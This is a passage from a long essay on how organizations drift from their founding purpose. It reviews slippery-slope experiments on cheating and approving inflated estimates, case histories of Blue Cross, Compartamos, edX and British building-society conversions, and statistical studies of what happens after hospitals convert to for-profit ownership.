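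The payments resembled those of an auditor whose client pays the bill. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so 56 cents for a $14 one. One time in ten, a computer checked the estimate, and they lost $5 if it was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate that was more than 10% off was therefore worth about 6 cents on average.

Three more studies changed the task or the payments. The table gives the share of inflated estimates that each group approved.

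| Study | People | Payment for approvers | Gradual group | Abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of the estimate, with a possible fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same as study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same as study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

The differences were large; in study 1 the gap was almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation. In study 2, participants also made their own estimates after round 12 and earned money only if they were accurate. The gradual group's average estimate was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23, so the rising figures seem to have misled people about the jars as well as making them more tolerant.

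### The missing data

These numbers are no longer reliable. On the website Many Co-Authors, people who published with Francesca Gino report where their data came from. Max Bazerman, her co-author on the 2009 paper, states there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data and cannot reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a "representative study" from the paper, which did not confirm the original finding, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He did not name the study or give the number of participants, and the link to the details is missing from his note.

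Harvard's internal report concluded that Gino had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* in *The Atlantic*, but the 2009 paper is not among them. The researchers who run the blog Data Colada had reported evidence of fraud in the four to the university in 2021, as they recount in *Clusterfake*. Gino denies any misconduct. The bloggers also wrote that they believed many more of her papers contained fake data, but that was a judgment about her work as a whole.

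The 2009 paper contains an arithmetic slip. The significance test for study 2 assumes 200 answers, but 74 people answering twice give only 148. The printed value, 24.10, comes from treating 43% and 12% as counts out of 100. The corrected value is about 17.8, which would still be significant. A slip like this is not a sign of fabrication.

A second failed replication is easy to confuse with Bazerman's, but it concerns a different effect. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless* lists a failed attempt by Li and colleagues in 2025 to replicate a 2010 study by Gino, Shu and Bazerman. Bazerman posted a nearly identical statement about it.

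After the failed replication, the 2009 paper gives no usable evidence that gradual change affects approval, though people still cite it for that idea. But a single failed replication of unknown size can't show that there is no effect.

### When people do the cheating themselves

Other teams have studied the person who cheats instead of the person who approves. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and colleagues (2015) gave people problems to solve over three rounds, with chances to cheat for money. According to the researchers' summary in Big Think, when the reward for cheating rose gradually, 50% of people cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last, for $2.50. In another group, which could not cheat until the last round, only about 30% did.

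Part of that gap may come from practice. By the last round, the gradual group had already had two chances to cheat and had seen nothing bad happen, which would probably make people bolder.

In another of their experiments, people judged for 50 rounds which side of a box held more dots, and one side paid better whatever the truth was. For one group the temptation to lie grew through the session, and for the other it appeared only in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data from the 92 participants and found that 26.1% of the gradual group and 6.5% of the abrupt group ended up giving the better-paid answer every time. If the groups were equal in size, that is 12 people and 3 people.

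Welsh and colleagues blamed moral disengagement, meaning the excuses people use to avoid feeling guilty. They interrupted the dots task to ask participants how much they agreed with such excuses, for example that picking the wrong side was fine "as long as you tried". The gradual group made more excuses, and people who made more excuses cheated more. But according to Reeck and Ariely, all fifteen of these cheaters had begun their unbroken run of better-paid answers before the interruption, so the excuses may have come after the cheating.

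Garrett and colleagues (2016) asked people to advise a partner on how much money a jar held, and sometimes paid them more if the partner overestimated. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* summarizes their finding that lies benefiting the liar grew over the session, while activity fell in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. A larger fall from one trial to the next predicted a larger increase in the next lie. This fits the idea that people get used to lying, though many things besides guilt affect the amygdala. The experiment did not compare gradual with abrupt change.

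Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis of the 25 people in the scanner gives a reason to doubt that the change lasts. In blocks where lying paid the adviser and hurt the partner, 52% ended up lying at every opportunity, but only 8% of the same people did in blocks where lying cost the adviser money. In Scott Alexander's thought experiment, each pill changes Gandhi's values, whereas these people went back to honest answers when the payment changed.

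### Showing people their own record

Reeck and Ariely also ran the dots task themselves, and one of their experiments resembles a cumulative review. After each trial, 40 participants saw their total earnings. Another 39 saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right" so far, which a careful participant could have counted without help. Of those who saw their earnings, 45.0% ended up giving the better-paid answer every time, compared with 10.3% of those who saw the tally.

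People who cheated continuously also rated their own conduct as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs. They apparently knew they were cheating, which counts against the idea that gradual change works because people don't notice it. The tally may have worked by making the pattern embarrassing or by suggesting that someone was watching. A board that already knows how far it has moved might not respond to either.

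In an earlier experiment with 78 students, participants could switch halfway through the paid rounds to equal pay for both answers, which removed the temptation to cheat but cost them money. Among those who had been fairly honest, 68.1% switched, compared with five of the fifteen continuous cheaters. Voluntary commitments may therefore attract mostly the people who need them least. Because participants chose their own payment, the comparison can't show what the switch caused.

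Reeck and Ariely posted the data from their experiments so others can check them, which matters because of the field's record. Ariely, Gino and Bazerman wrote a 2012 paper with two others on whether signing a pledge makes people honest. According to City Journal, someone had doctored the data in at least two of its three experiments, apparently through two separate processes involving different people. Ariely has denied falsifying data, and co-authorship is not evidence that a person did so. Twenty-five teams also repeated an older experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely with 5,786 people and could not reproduce its finding that recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating, according to *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*.

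### Small requests before large ones

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawns. About 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny safe-driving sign. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and a common explanation is that people who have said yes once come to see themselves as helpful.

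Later studies found much weaker effects. Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of them in 1983 and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Still, this is the best-supported finding of the group, since many independent teams contributed to it. The studies also resemble a board's situation more closely in one respect, because nobody in them was doing anything wrong, and neither were the charity's trustees when they approved a small fee in 2008.

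### When the sudden offer wins

In *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017), by contrast, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit severe bribery when the chance came suddenly than when they worked up to it. Participants competed for a prize and could bribe an official to win it. Some could go straight to a severe bribe, while others began with a milder one. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) reports that this was the pattern across four studies. The two routes paid the same, so money doesn't explain the difference.

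Jacobs wrote in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that the research disputed the whole idea of a slippery slope. Köbis and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that corruption does not *always* emerge gradually.

These results could differ from those of Welsh and colleagues because the steps were of a different kind. Someone judging a cloud of dots can give a wrong answer and half believe it, but nobody pays a bribe by mistake. When every step is plainly wrong, a person who moves gradually has to find an excuse several times, while a person who pays one large bribe needs only one. If so, small steps make wrongdoing easier to accept mostly when each step could seem innocent, as nearly all of the charity's steps could.

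The two results can also both be true because steps give people more chances to refuse. Suppose 45% of people would accept a large bribe offered at once, while 60% would accept a small one, and 60% of those would then accept the large one. The small bribe makes the large one easier to accept, but only 36% of people accept the large one after the small one. An organization loses this protection when its members change. For example, a trustee who joined the charity in 2016 had no chance to refuse the 2008 fee.

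Gaining or losing money may also affect whether people cheat. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which a rigged slot machine made some of 89 people lose $2.50 before each round of the dots task and let the others win the same amount. By the fourth round, 66% of the losers were cheating continuously, against 26% of the winners. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen*, from December 2025, also treats satisfaction with pay as a condition that can make the slippery-slope effect disappear. An organization that has just lost its funding is more like the participants who lost money.

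Other experiments found no general tendency to escalate. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), lying tended to decline over time, perhaps because participants were paid for every trial, whereas Garrett and colleagues paid for one trial picked at random. In three studies in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* (2020), people who excused a first unethical act were more likely to go further, but mainly if being moral was not central to how they saw themselves. Small steps therefore seem to make people more likely to accept a doubtful result in some settings, but nobody has reliably measured how much more likely.

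### From one person at a screen to a board

These participants made dozens of similar choices within an hour, alone, for small sums. Reeck and Ariely warn that people may be less prone to continuous cheating when the temptations differ or come further apart, because each then looks like a separate event. The same spacing could make a board more prone to drift, because trustees who see each change as a separate event don't add the changes up.

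The laboratory tasks also have correct answers, so a $14 estimate for a $10 jar is wrong whatever the approver's reasons. The charity's contracts with private schools were not wrong in that sense, and there was a respectable argument for them. A drifting board mostly hears good reasons, and experiments on cheating can't show how people respond to a long series of those.

Boards also argue, take advice and record their reasons. Having to give written reasons might make trustees more careful, or it might give them ready excuses. Sharing the decision might make them less careful. Gino and Bazerman suggested that some of their participants approved bad estimates because they knew someone else might check, and trustees likewise know that auditors, lawyers or the attorney general might review their decisions.

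A closer experiment would use a chain of small committees. Each would receive the current policy and the previous committee's minutes, decide on one proposed change, and pass the result to a committee of new members. Half of the chains would also see the founding charter and a list of every change since. After ten committees, the difference between the two groups' policies would directly measure the effect of cumulative review.

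## Case histories: nonprofits and mutuals that became businesses

The Blue Cross health plans in the United States, the Mexican lender Compartamos and the online-course provider edX all began as nonprofits. Investors now own edX, Compartamos and many of the Blue Cross plans. Their histories are messier than the invented tutoring charity's, because Blue Cross has no single founding text, Compartamos's founders expected it to become a business, and edX's founders sold it themselves.

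### Blue Cross: a rule the members could repeal

Blue Cross grew out of a 1929 arrangement in Dallas, in which schoolteachers paid a hospital 50 cents a month for up to 21 days of care a year. Similar plans spread across the country under one name, which a national association came to license. Each plan was local and ran its own affairs. Consumer Reports (2013), which took the public's side in the later disputes, describes the original intention as affordable coverage from nonprofits with a community focus. "Affordable" is too vague to track, but two early commitments are specific enough to use as a baseline. The plans were nonprofits, and they generally charged everyone in a community the same premium.

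| Year | Step | Who approved it | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s onward | Plans start to price some groups by their expected medical costs | Individual plans | Commercial insurers are offering healthy groups lower prices |
| 1986 | The plans lose their exemption from federal income tax | Congress | They operate much like commercial insurers |
| 1993 | Blue Cross of California sells shares in a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint | The plan's board | The business needs capital |
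| 1994 | The national association admits for-profit plans | The member plans | Members are losing customers to for-profit rivals |
| 1996 | The California plan converts and leaves more than $3 billion to two foundations | The plan's board and a state regulator | The business needs capital; the state wants the charitable assets kept for the public |
| 2001 | Anthem, a mutual that grew out of the Indiana plan, converts and sells shares | Policyholders and the state insurance commissioner | The business needs capital |
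| 2004 | Anthem and WellPoint merge | Shareholders, state regulators and the association | A larger company can spread its costs |

The merged company, called Elevance Health since 2022, is one of the largest health insurers in the country and runs Blue plans in 14 states.

The 1994 vote removed a barrier to conversion but did not itself convert any plan, and the plans that voted were the ones the barrier restrained. California's plan was already selling shares through its subsidiary. A letter from the law firm Manatt, Phelps & Phillips (1990) to the Federal Election Commission described the plans as nonprofits, although twelve of them were regulated as mutual insurers and two as stock insurers. Many needed a state official's consent to change their rates or benefits. Outside checks therefore covered prices closely, while the ownership rule depended on the member plans' continued support.

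They had a real reason to drop it because health maintenance organizations, which offer cheaper insurance by limiting patients to certain doctors, were taking their customers. Enrolment had fallen from 87 million in 1980 to 66 million by the mid-1990s, according to California Healthline's *BLUE CROSS/BLUE SHIELD*. Nonprofit status had not guaranteed good management either. GAO (1994), the investigative office of Congress, reported that the West Virginia plan's failure in 1990 had left thousands of people with unpaid claims, and that investigators had found mismanagement at three others. This supports the reading that the plans adapted sensibly.

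Competition made conversion attractive to Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans but did not make it necessary, since plans facing much the same competition did not all convert. Gray (2003) counted conversions in more than a dozen states. By then, Maryland had refused a proposal from CareFirst, Kansas had refused another, and a plan in North Carolina had withdrawn its own. In most of the country the plans stayed nonprofit or mutual, and they still insure tens of millions of people.

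Money also gave some managers a reason to reinterpret their plan's original mission. The plans together held $75 billion, and people disagreed about whether it belonged to policyholders, shareholders, managers or the public. Consumer Reports recounts that after 1994 some plans denied that they were charities or owed their assets to any charitable purpose. If they were right, they had no charitable mission to drift from. Because so much money was at stake, a plan's own account of its origins is poor evidence of whether it was a charity.

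Drift in the strict sense fits the decades before 1994 quite well, because dozens of separate boards were answering local problems and nobody had authority over the whole. After 1994 the conversions look deliberate, since each needed a proposal, a filing and usually a regulator's consent. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* records that Colorado's plan merged with Nevada's, forgiving $9.8 million of debt, and filed to convert two weeks later. The short gap suggests that the conversion was prepared in advance.

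When Anthem and WellPoint proposed to merge, some sixty years after the founders built the plans, Congressman Pete Stark warned that more plans would convert to for-profit companies and turn "from meeting community needs to meeting needs of Wall Street".

### Compartamos: the founders expected a company

Compartamos opened in 1990 as a charity making tiny loans to poor women, mostly in rural Mexico. Its leaders wanted to reach a million of them as quickly as possible. After its shares went on sale in 2007, CGAP (2007), a group of aid donors housed at the World Bank, traced how the charity had become a business. CGAP had given Compartamos $2 million in 1996, so it had an interest in finding that donors' money was well spent, which makes its criticisms more persuasive than its reassurances.

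| Year | Step | Who approved it | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The effective interest rate rises above 100% a year | Founders and managers | The peso has collapsed and inflation is high |
| Late 1990s | The rate stays high after inflation falls | Founders and managers | Profits will pay for loans to new clients |
| 2000 | Lending moves to a for-profit finance company | The charity and its fellow investors | Commercial lenders will finance faster growth |
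| 2002 | The company sells its first bonds | The company, with a World Bank affiliate guaranteeing part of most issues | The same |
| 2006 | The company becomes a bank | The Mexican government | A bank can take deposits |
| 2007 | Owners sell 30% of their shares to the public | The shareholders | Commercial investors will treat lending to the poor as real banking |

The decision to keep the 1995 rate looks most like drift. Compartamos had raised the rate because of an emergency, and it kept the rate for a different reason after the emergency ended. But the same people made both decisions, and they discussed a cut before rejecting it. CGAP thinks they could defend the choice while Compartamos was a charity, because every peso of profit remained available to poor Mexicans. Keeping the rate amounted to overcharging present clients to benefit future ones. Once private investors owned part of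 the lender, some of that overcharge belonged to them, so CGAP dates the conflict between clients and owners to 2000 and thinks the share sale made it visible.

The sale made it very visible. The original owners had paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000. They sold 30% of them for about $450 million, which valued the whole bank at more than $1.5 billion. Their return was about 100% a year, since $6 million doubled every year for eight years is about $1.5 billion. None of the $450 million went to the bank, because the owners were selling existing shares. Nonprofit and public bodies received about five eighths of the proceeds, including more than $100 million for the original charity, which planned to spend it on health and nutrition. Private individuals, including directors and managers, received more than $150 million.

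### Did the rates have to be so high?

In 2005 Compartamos earned 86% a year in interest on its loans, compared with a median of 31% for small lenders worldwide. With tax, clients paid over 100%. Much of that gap came from costs. Small loans are expensive to administer in relation to their size, and Compartamos's were tiny. CGAP's breakdown for each 100 pesos on loan is:

| Use of a year's income on 100 pesos | Pesos |
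|---|---|
| Staff, branches and other running costs | 36.4 |
| Profit | 23.6 |
| Cost of borrowed money | 13.6 |
| Taxes | 11.3 |
| Bad loans | 3.4 |

If Compartamos had accepted the 15% return on equity that was normal for Mexican banks, its interest rate would have fallen from 86% to 68%. That is still high by world standards, and the nonprofit lender FINCA charged 89% in Mexico. The interest rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a lost mission, because it mostly reflects loan size. The profit is harder to excuse. CGAP was nearly certain that after 2000 Compartamos had turned away socially minded investors whose money could have funded growth at lower interest rates. It also asked why the three institutions that owned two thirds of the shares, all with development aims, hadn't insisted on a better deal for clients.

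Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and popularized such lending, was much harsher. In an interview reproduced in NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007), he complained that microcredit existed "to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender". Grameen charged 20%. Carlos Danel, Compartamos's co-chief executive, replied that its rates were appropriate and had fallen by 30% in six years. Star Tribune's *In microfinance, can greed be good?* (2008), a reprint from *The Economist*, largely sided with him. Compartamos had grown from 61,000 clients in 2000 to more than 900,000, and seven new regulated lenders had followed it into the market. In *What Would Leland Stanford Do?*, Lewis (2007), who ran a rival model of financing small lenders, doubted that competition would help the poor soon and asked why today's borrower should pay too much so that tomorrow's could be offered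 the same terms.

An experiment later tested part of this dispute. Karlan and Zinman randomly assigned 80 regions to one of two interest rate cuts and reported the results in *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (2013). From May 2007, less than a month after the share sale, Compartamos cut its yearly rate by 10 percentage points in some regions and by 20 in the others. A 1% lower rate increased borrowing by about 1.1% in the first year and about 2.9% by the third. The extra income and extra costs cancelled out, so profits did not change. Compartamos could evidently have served more women at lower rates without hurting its shareholders, at least by 2007. The experiment doesn't show whether it could have done so in the 1990s, when it had no bonds, no banking licence and few willing lenders.

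The result also counts against the simplest story about the share sale, in which new shareholders push prices up. Compartamos made both cuts permanent, but its rates remained high, and *What Win-Win Lost* (Morduch and Ogden, 2024) still describes it as charging around 100% a year. Morduch and Ogden argue that the whole industry had justified such rates by assuming that poor borrowers cared about getting a loan but very little about its price, which studies in Mexico and Bangladesh contradict.

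### Whose expectations did Compartamos violate?

The last test of a trace is whether the founders had rejected the result, and Compartamos's founders had not. According to CGAP, everyone involved, including the donors, understood from the beginning that serving very large numbers of women would probably require a for-profit company. Compartamos also met its founders' target, passing a million clients and reaching 2.3 million by 2012. Its parent company, Gentera, earned 2,342 million pesos in the third quarter of 2026, 8.6% more than a year earlier (El Economista, *Gentera reportó utilidades por 2,342 millones de pesos en el tercer trimestre*, 2026).

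The record therefore fits an announced strategy that its planners regarded as the best means to an unchanged end. Danel and his co-founder Carlos Labarthe said as much in 2008. Their *A Letter to Our Peers* describes the mission as creating opportunities for people who had been excluded from them, which is so broad that hardly any interest rate could violate it. NextBillion's *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO* (2008) quotes their view that "there is no agreement" on how much profit is compatible with a social purpose.

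The donors' case comes closer to drift in the strict sense. CGAP admitted that its 1996 grant set no conditions on future interest rates or profits, and that it had barely considered what private investors might do with the lender ten years later. It had trusted the founders' motives or, failing those, competition. Lewis points out that as late as 2005 CGAP praised Compartamos for making money while remaining "true to its mission". The donors approved of each stage between the grant and the share sale, but the overall result shocked many of them. Yunus, who hadn't founded Compartamos, was angry for a different reason, because he judged it against his own idea of what microcredit was for.

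Average loan size, a popular measure of drift toward richer clients, is also unreliable in this case. The average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, but CGAP attributes much of the rise to the removal of a low limit on first loans, after which almost every new client chose the largest amount on offer. CGAP thought the locations of new branches would be better evidence, and had no data showing a move to richer neighbourhoods.

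### edX: founders who sold

Harvard and MIT started edX in 2012 to offer university courses online. According to *2U Buys edX for $800M, In Surprise End to Nonprofit MOOC Provider* (Young, 2021), they presented it as a nonprofit alternative to for-profit providers. That gives a usable baseline for judging changes to its legal form. The promise of access was looser, since a course can be free to watch while the exam and the certificate cost money. edX stopped issuing free certificates at the end of 2015, and in 2018 it began to charge for graded assignments in many courses. Each change brought in revenue and left the lectures free. A critic quoted in Tech & Learning accused edX of "Coursera envy", meaning that it copied the plan of a better-funded commercial rival instead of listening to its partner universities.

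On 29 June 2021 the universities announced that 2U, a publicly traded company that ran online degrees for colleges, would buy edX for $800 million. The universities had each put in $40 million, and edX had lost $17.4 million on revenue of $84.7 million in the 2020 fiscal year, according to Harvard Magazine (2021). Enrolments had jumped during the pandemic, but so had the competition, and keeping up would take large investments that the universities did not want to make. Coursera had gone public three months earlier.

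The edX board approved the sale with the support of the leaders of Harvard and MIT, but most professors learned of it late. MIT News explained that talks with a publicly traded company have to be confidential, and that MIT had consulted its governing board's executive committee and some faculty experts since early 2021. The sale also needed the Massachusetts attorney general's approval (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard and MIT to Sell edX for $800 million*, 2021).

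The universities tried to preserve edX's mission in the sale. MIT told its staff and students in a letter, *A new future for edX*, that edX would become a public benefit company, with its commitment to the public good written into the new charter. 2U also promised to protect learners' data, keep free and low-cost courses, and maintain the open-source software. After edX repaid $30 million of loans, the remaining proceeds went to a new nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, that works on unequal access to education.

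2U had borrowed heavily to buy edX. Its business shrank, and in July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy. It emerged that September as a private company owned by its lenders, whom neither university had chosen. The promises in the charter could bind 2U's conduct, but they couldn't keep it solvent or determine who would own it next.

A single open reversal fits best of the four readings. The fees of 2015 and 2018 were commercial pivots that made the service more like Coursera, but they did not oblige anyone to sell, and nearly all of the departure from the nonprofit baseline came from one decision, the sale. The sale was open only after the fact, so the word "open" fits a little less well. A plan from the start seems unlikely, since the founders spent $80 million and received none of the proceeds beyond their loans.

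Whether the sale was also sensible depends on the purpose it is judged against. The nonprofit platform that Harvard and MIT advertised in 2012 no longer exists. But if the purpose was to widen access to education, the founders exchanged a loss-making website for $800 million just before the market for such companies collapsed, and the sale's success depends on what Axim achieves with the money. The universities have defended the sale as a way to widen access.

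### British building societies: a vote with a bonus attached

A building society takes savings and lends them as mortgages, and its savers and borrowers own it. With no shareholders to pay, it can usually charge less for loans and pay more on deposits than a bank. From 1986 the law let a society become a bank if its members voted for it. If the vote passed, every qualifying member received free shares or cash, however they had voted. The payments were often worth hundreds of pounds or more and came out of reserves that earlier generations had built up.

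Abbey National converted in 1989. Several more followed in the mid-1990s, and in 1997 the Halifax, the Woolwich, Alliance & Leicester and Northern Rock all sold shares. By then "carpetbaggers" were opening accounts in the remaining societies only in the hope of a payment. In 1999 Stephen Major, a plumber from Northern Ireland, forced a vote on conversion at Bradford & Bingley and won easily. The Independent's *There's still room for the mutuals* reported that 1.6 million members had taken part, a record for the society, and that eight of the ten largest societies had chosen to convert.

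The converted societies did not last as independent banks. According to Economics Help, Abbey National and Alliance & Leicester became part of the Spanish group Santander, and Cheltenham & Gloucester became part of Lloyds. The government took over Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley in 2008, and the free shares that members had kept became worthless. The mutual sector survives, and the Building Societies Association reports 49 members today, though not all of them are building societies.

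Some managers argued that competition had made mutual ownership obsolete. *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK* (Stephens, 2001) examined every society that converted and rejected this argument. It concluded that changes in the industry had given lenders a choice of strategies and forced conversion only where a large bank took over a small society. *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* (Co-op News) describes how societies once depended on the big banks to process payments for their current accounts. Later reforms allowed the larger societies to modernize without converting, by joining the payment systems directly and saving the fees.

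Directors also had a financial motive for conversion. *Conversion, performance and executive compensation in UK building societies* (2004) found that pay for boards and chief executives rose sharply afterward, by more than company performance justified. The paper treats higher pay as one possible cause of conversion among several. The pay rises alone are weak evidence that directors planned conversions for their own gain, and in the late 1990s much of the pressure to convert came from members.

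Each society's conversion is most naturally read as a single open change, because members received a dated proposal, knew what they would be paid, and voted. The change across the whole sector is closer to Alfred Kahn's railway example. Millions of people decided whether to take a payment from their own society, but none voted on whether Britain should keep a large mutual mortgage market. Future members, who would have paid lower rates, had no vote.

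### How Nationwide stayed mutual

Nationwide faced the same pressure and remained a building society. Nationwide's *The start of something good* dates the members' choice to 1997, when carpetbaggers stood for the board and lost. In 1998 members narrowly rejected a direct motion to convert, and in 2001 the board refused another attempt led by carpetbaggers. The South China Morning Post described the choice as one between a single handout of free shares and the better rates mutuals usually offer. Nationwide's management had argued for staying mutual, and that may have mattered as much as the members' preferences. At most of the societies that converted, the board had recommended conversion.

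In November 1997, between the two votes, Nationwide began requiring anyone who opened an account to agree that any windfall from a future conversion would go to charity. Other societies also adopted this rule, known as charitable assignment. It removes the reason to join in order to vote for a payout, though societies can still convert and members who joined earlier keep their claim. Its effect grows with time. If a tenth of the members left each year and new ones replaced them, after seven years fewer than half of those voting would have any money at stake.

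The rule also changes how newer members vote, because a member who would get no payout needs only a slight preference for cheap mortgages to vote against conversion. Charitable assignment also avoids the problem with Gandhi's oath, because it doesn't rely on later members holding the founders' values. It does nothing about directors who want higher salaries, or about a society that is losing money and needs a rescuer. Nationwide's members rejected conversion in 1998, when nearly all of them still stood to gain, so the rule can't explain that result.

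### What hand-picked cases cannot show

Writers choose cases like Blue Cross and Compartamos because people were angry about how they turned out. That anger also leads people to investigate and document what happened. CGAP would have had no reason to reconstruct Compartamos's interest rates since 1995 without the 2007 share sale, and no one compiles such a record for a lender that kept its rates low. A collection of these histories will therefore show small approved steps before nearly every bad outcome, whether or not such steps usually lead to one.

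Suppose 610 out of 1,000 nonprofits make several small commercial changes over twenty years, and ten of them end up as ordinary businesses. Someone who studies only those ten will find small commercial changes in every case, but will miss the 600 nonprofits that charged a few fees, signed a few contracts and carried on with their work. A board that took the ten as typical might refuse to charge a fee that it needs to stay open.

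Cases can still disprove general claims. Nationwide is enough to refute the idea that competition forced large building societies to convert, and Compartamos's rate cuts show that a share sale needn't raise prices. Comparing organizations that faced the same pressure also helps, as with the Blue plans that converted after 1994 and those that didn't. But the Blue plans were themselves chosen for study, and they attract attention because their conversions were large. To estimate how often drift happens, researchers need to list the organizations before they know the outcomes, as some economists have done with microfinance lenders.

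## Statistical studies: how often purpose changes and what follows

Economists have also compiled such lists for American hospitals, most of which are nonprofits or belong to a government. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, found that 509 of the 5,064 hospitals that did not operate for profit in 1991 had become for-profit by 2019, or about one in ten. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, counted 180 conversions to for-profit ownership between 1984 and 1995, and 148 away from it.

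Conversions are easy to count because they have a date, unlike most changes of purpose. Researchers therefore compare what organizations did before and after converting, using figures that thousands of them report, such as deaths, staff numbers and loan sizes.

### Deaths after a hospital converts

Picone and colleagues expected a for-profit owner to cut what patients can't see. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, pays hospitals a fixed price per stay based on the diagnosis, so a hospital keeps whatever it saves on care. Patients notice the food and the waiting room, but few would notice that a hospital had run fewer tests. It is also hard to blame the hospital if a patient dies at home months later.

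They linked a national survey of older people to Medicare records, which gave them 73,503 admissions at 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. The table gives the share of patients who died within a year of admission.

| Time of admission | Hospitals that became for-profit | Hospitals that stopped being for-profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more years before conversion | 25% | 28% |
| 3–4 years before | 29% | 16% |
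| 1–2 years before | 27% | 26% |
| Year of conversion | 25% | 26% |
| 1–2 years after | 39% | 22% |
| 3 or more years after | 33% | 18% |

Picone and colleagues then adjusted for the patients' age, diagnosis and disabilities. They compared each hospital with its own record five or more years before conversion, and removed national trends using hospitals that did not convert. The one-year death rate was 9 percentage points higher in the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, and the increase then disappeared. When they compared hospitals within the same area instead, a rise of about 5 points remained after three years.

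Staffing followed a similar course. The converting hospitals cut jobs, and cut total wages by even more, which suggests they lost some of their most skilled staff. They later reversed part of the cuts, and Picone and colleagues think the new managers did so after seeing the results of cutting too deeply. Operating margins were eventually 6 percentage points higher than they had been five or more years before conversion, though Medicare did not pay more per stay.

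The main weakness is that only about 200 of the admissions fell in the two years after a hospital became for-profit. A difference of nine percentage points among 200 patients is 18 deaths, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points. Death rates in groups this small vary a lot by chance. At the hospitals that stopped being for-profit, for example, the rate went from 28% to 16% and back up to 26% before they converted.

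### A larger study that found no harm

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converting hospitals had treated 1.8 million patients, according to Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014). The team compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after, leaving out the year of conversion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*. Total margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. Changes in death rates, quality of care and the share of poor or minority patients did not differ between the two groups. Jha told the Harvard Gazette, in *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014),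 that ownership was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

The different time windows can't explain the disagreement. Picone and colleagues found the extra deaths in the first two years after conversion, a period Joynt and colleagues also covered. Picone and colleagues used an earlier baseline, but the adjusted death rate at their converting hospitals was slightly lower just before conversion than at that baseline, so a later baseline would make the rise larger.

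Chance could explain it, since 18 deaths is a small number. But Picone and colleagues' result fits the older research, which generally linked conversions in the 1990s with higher margins and higher mortality, according to a summary by Joynt and colleagues quoted in The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Conversion may therefore have become less dangerous. Medicare began publishing quality scores for individual hospitals in the 2000s, which would have made hidden cuts riskier for a new owner. Sloan's review of evidence from the earlier period, *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (2002), reported more pneumonia complications after conversion but no change in deaths inside the hospital, where deaths are easiest to notice.

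Joynt and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness. Hospitals often convert after years of losses, so their margins might have recovered without converting, and care that looks unchanged might have been getting worse or better before the sale.

### Using state laws to isolate the effect

Herpfer and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using state laws. About half the states have passed laws that make conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. They scored each state from 0 to 3 by its number of legal hurdles and found that hospitals converted less often in states with higher scores. They then estimated the effect of conversion using only the differences in conversion that the laws explained. This method assumes that the laws affect a hospital's care only by making conversion less likely.

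They found that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and added beds for profitable surgery. Emergency visits rose at nearby nonprofit hospitals. In areas with a single hospital, conversion raised medical costs but had no measurable effect on deaths. Total profits did not rise significantly at the converted hospitals, because the hospitals lost donations and tax exemptions.

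The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because some of the estimates are too large to take literally. Emergency spending fell by $55,000 a bed for each standard deviation of for-profit status, but the average hospital spent about $40,000 a bed. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable is at most 0.5, so a full conversion would imply a cut of at least $110,000 a bed. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the hospitals whose conversion depended on the law were in serious financial trouble, which may have amplified the effect. The laws may also affect spending directly, since one of the three hurdles is a state review of major investments.

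The drop in Medicaid patients may be consistent with the findings of Joynt and colleagues, because Herpfer and colleagues counted days of care per bed rather than the share of patients who were poor. A hospital that treats fewer people of every kind can provide fewer days of care per bed while the share of its patients who are poor stays the same. Herpfer told the Darden School of Business that people could find data to confirm whatever they believed about for-profit hospitals.

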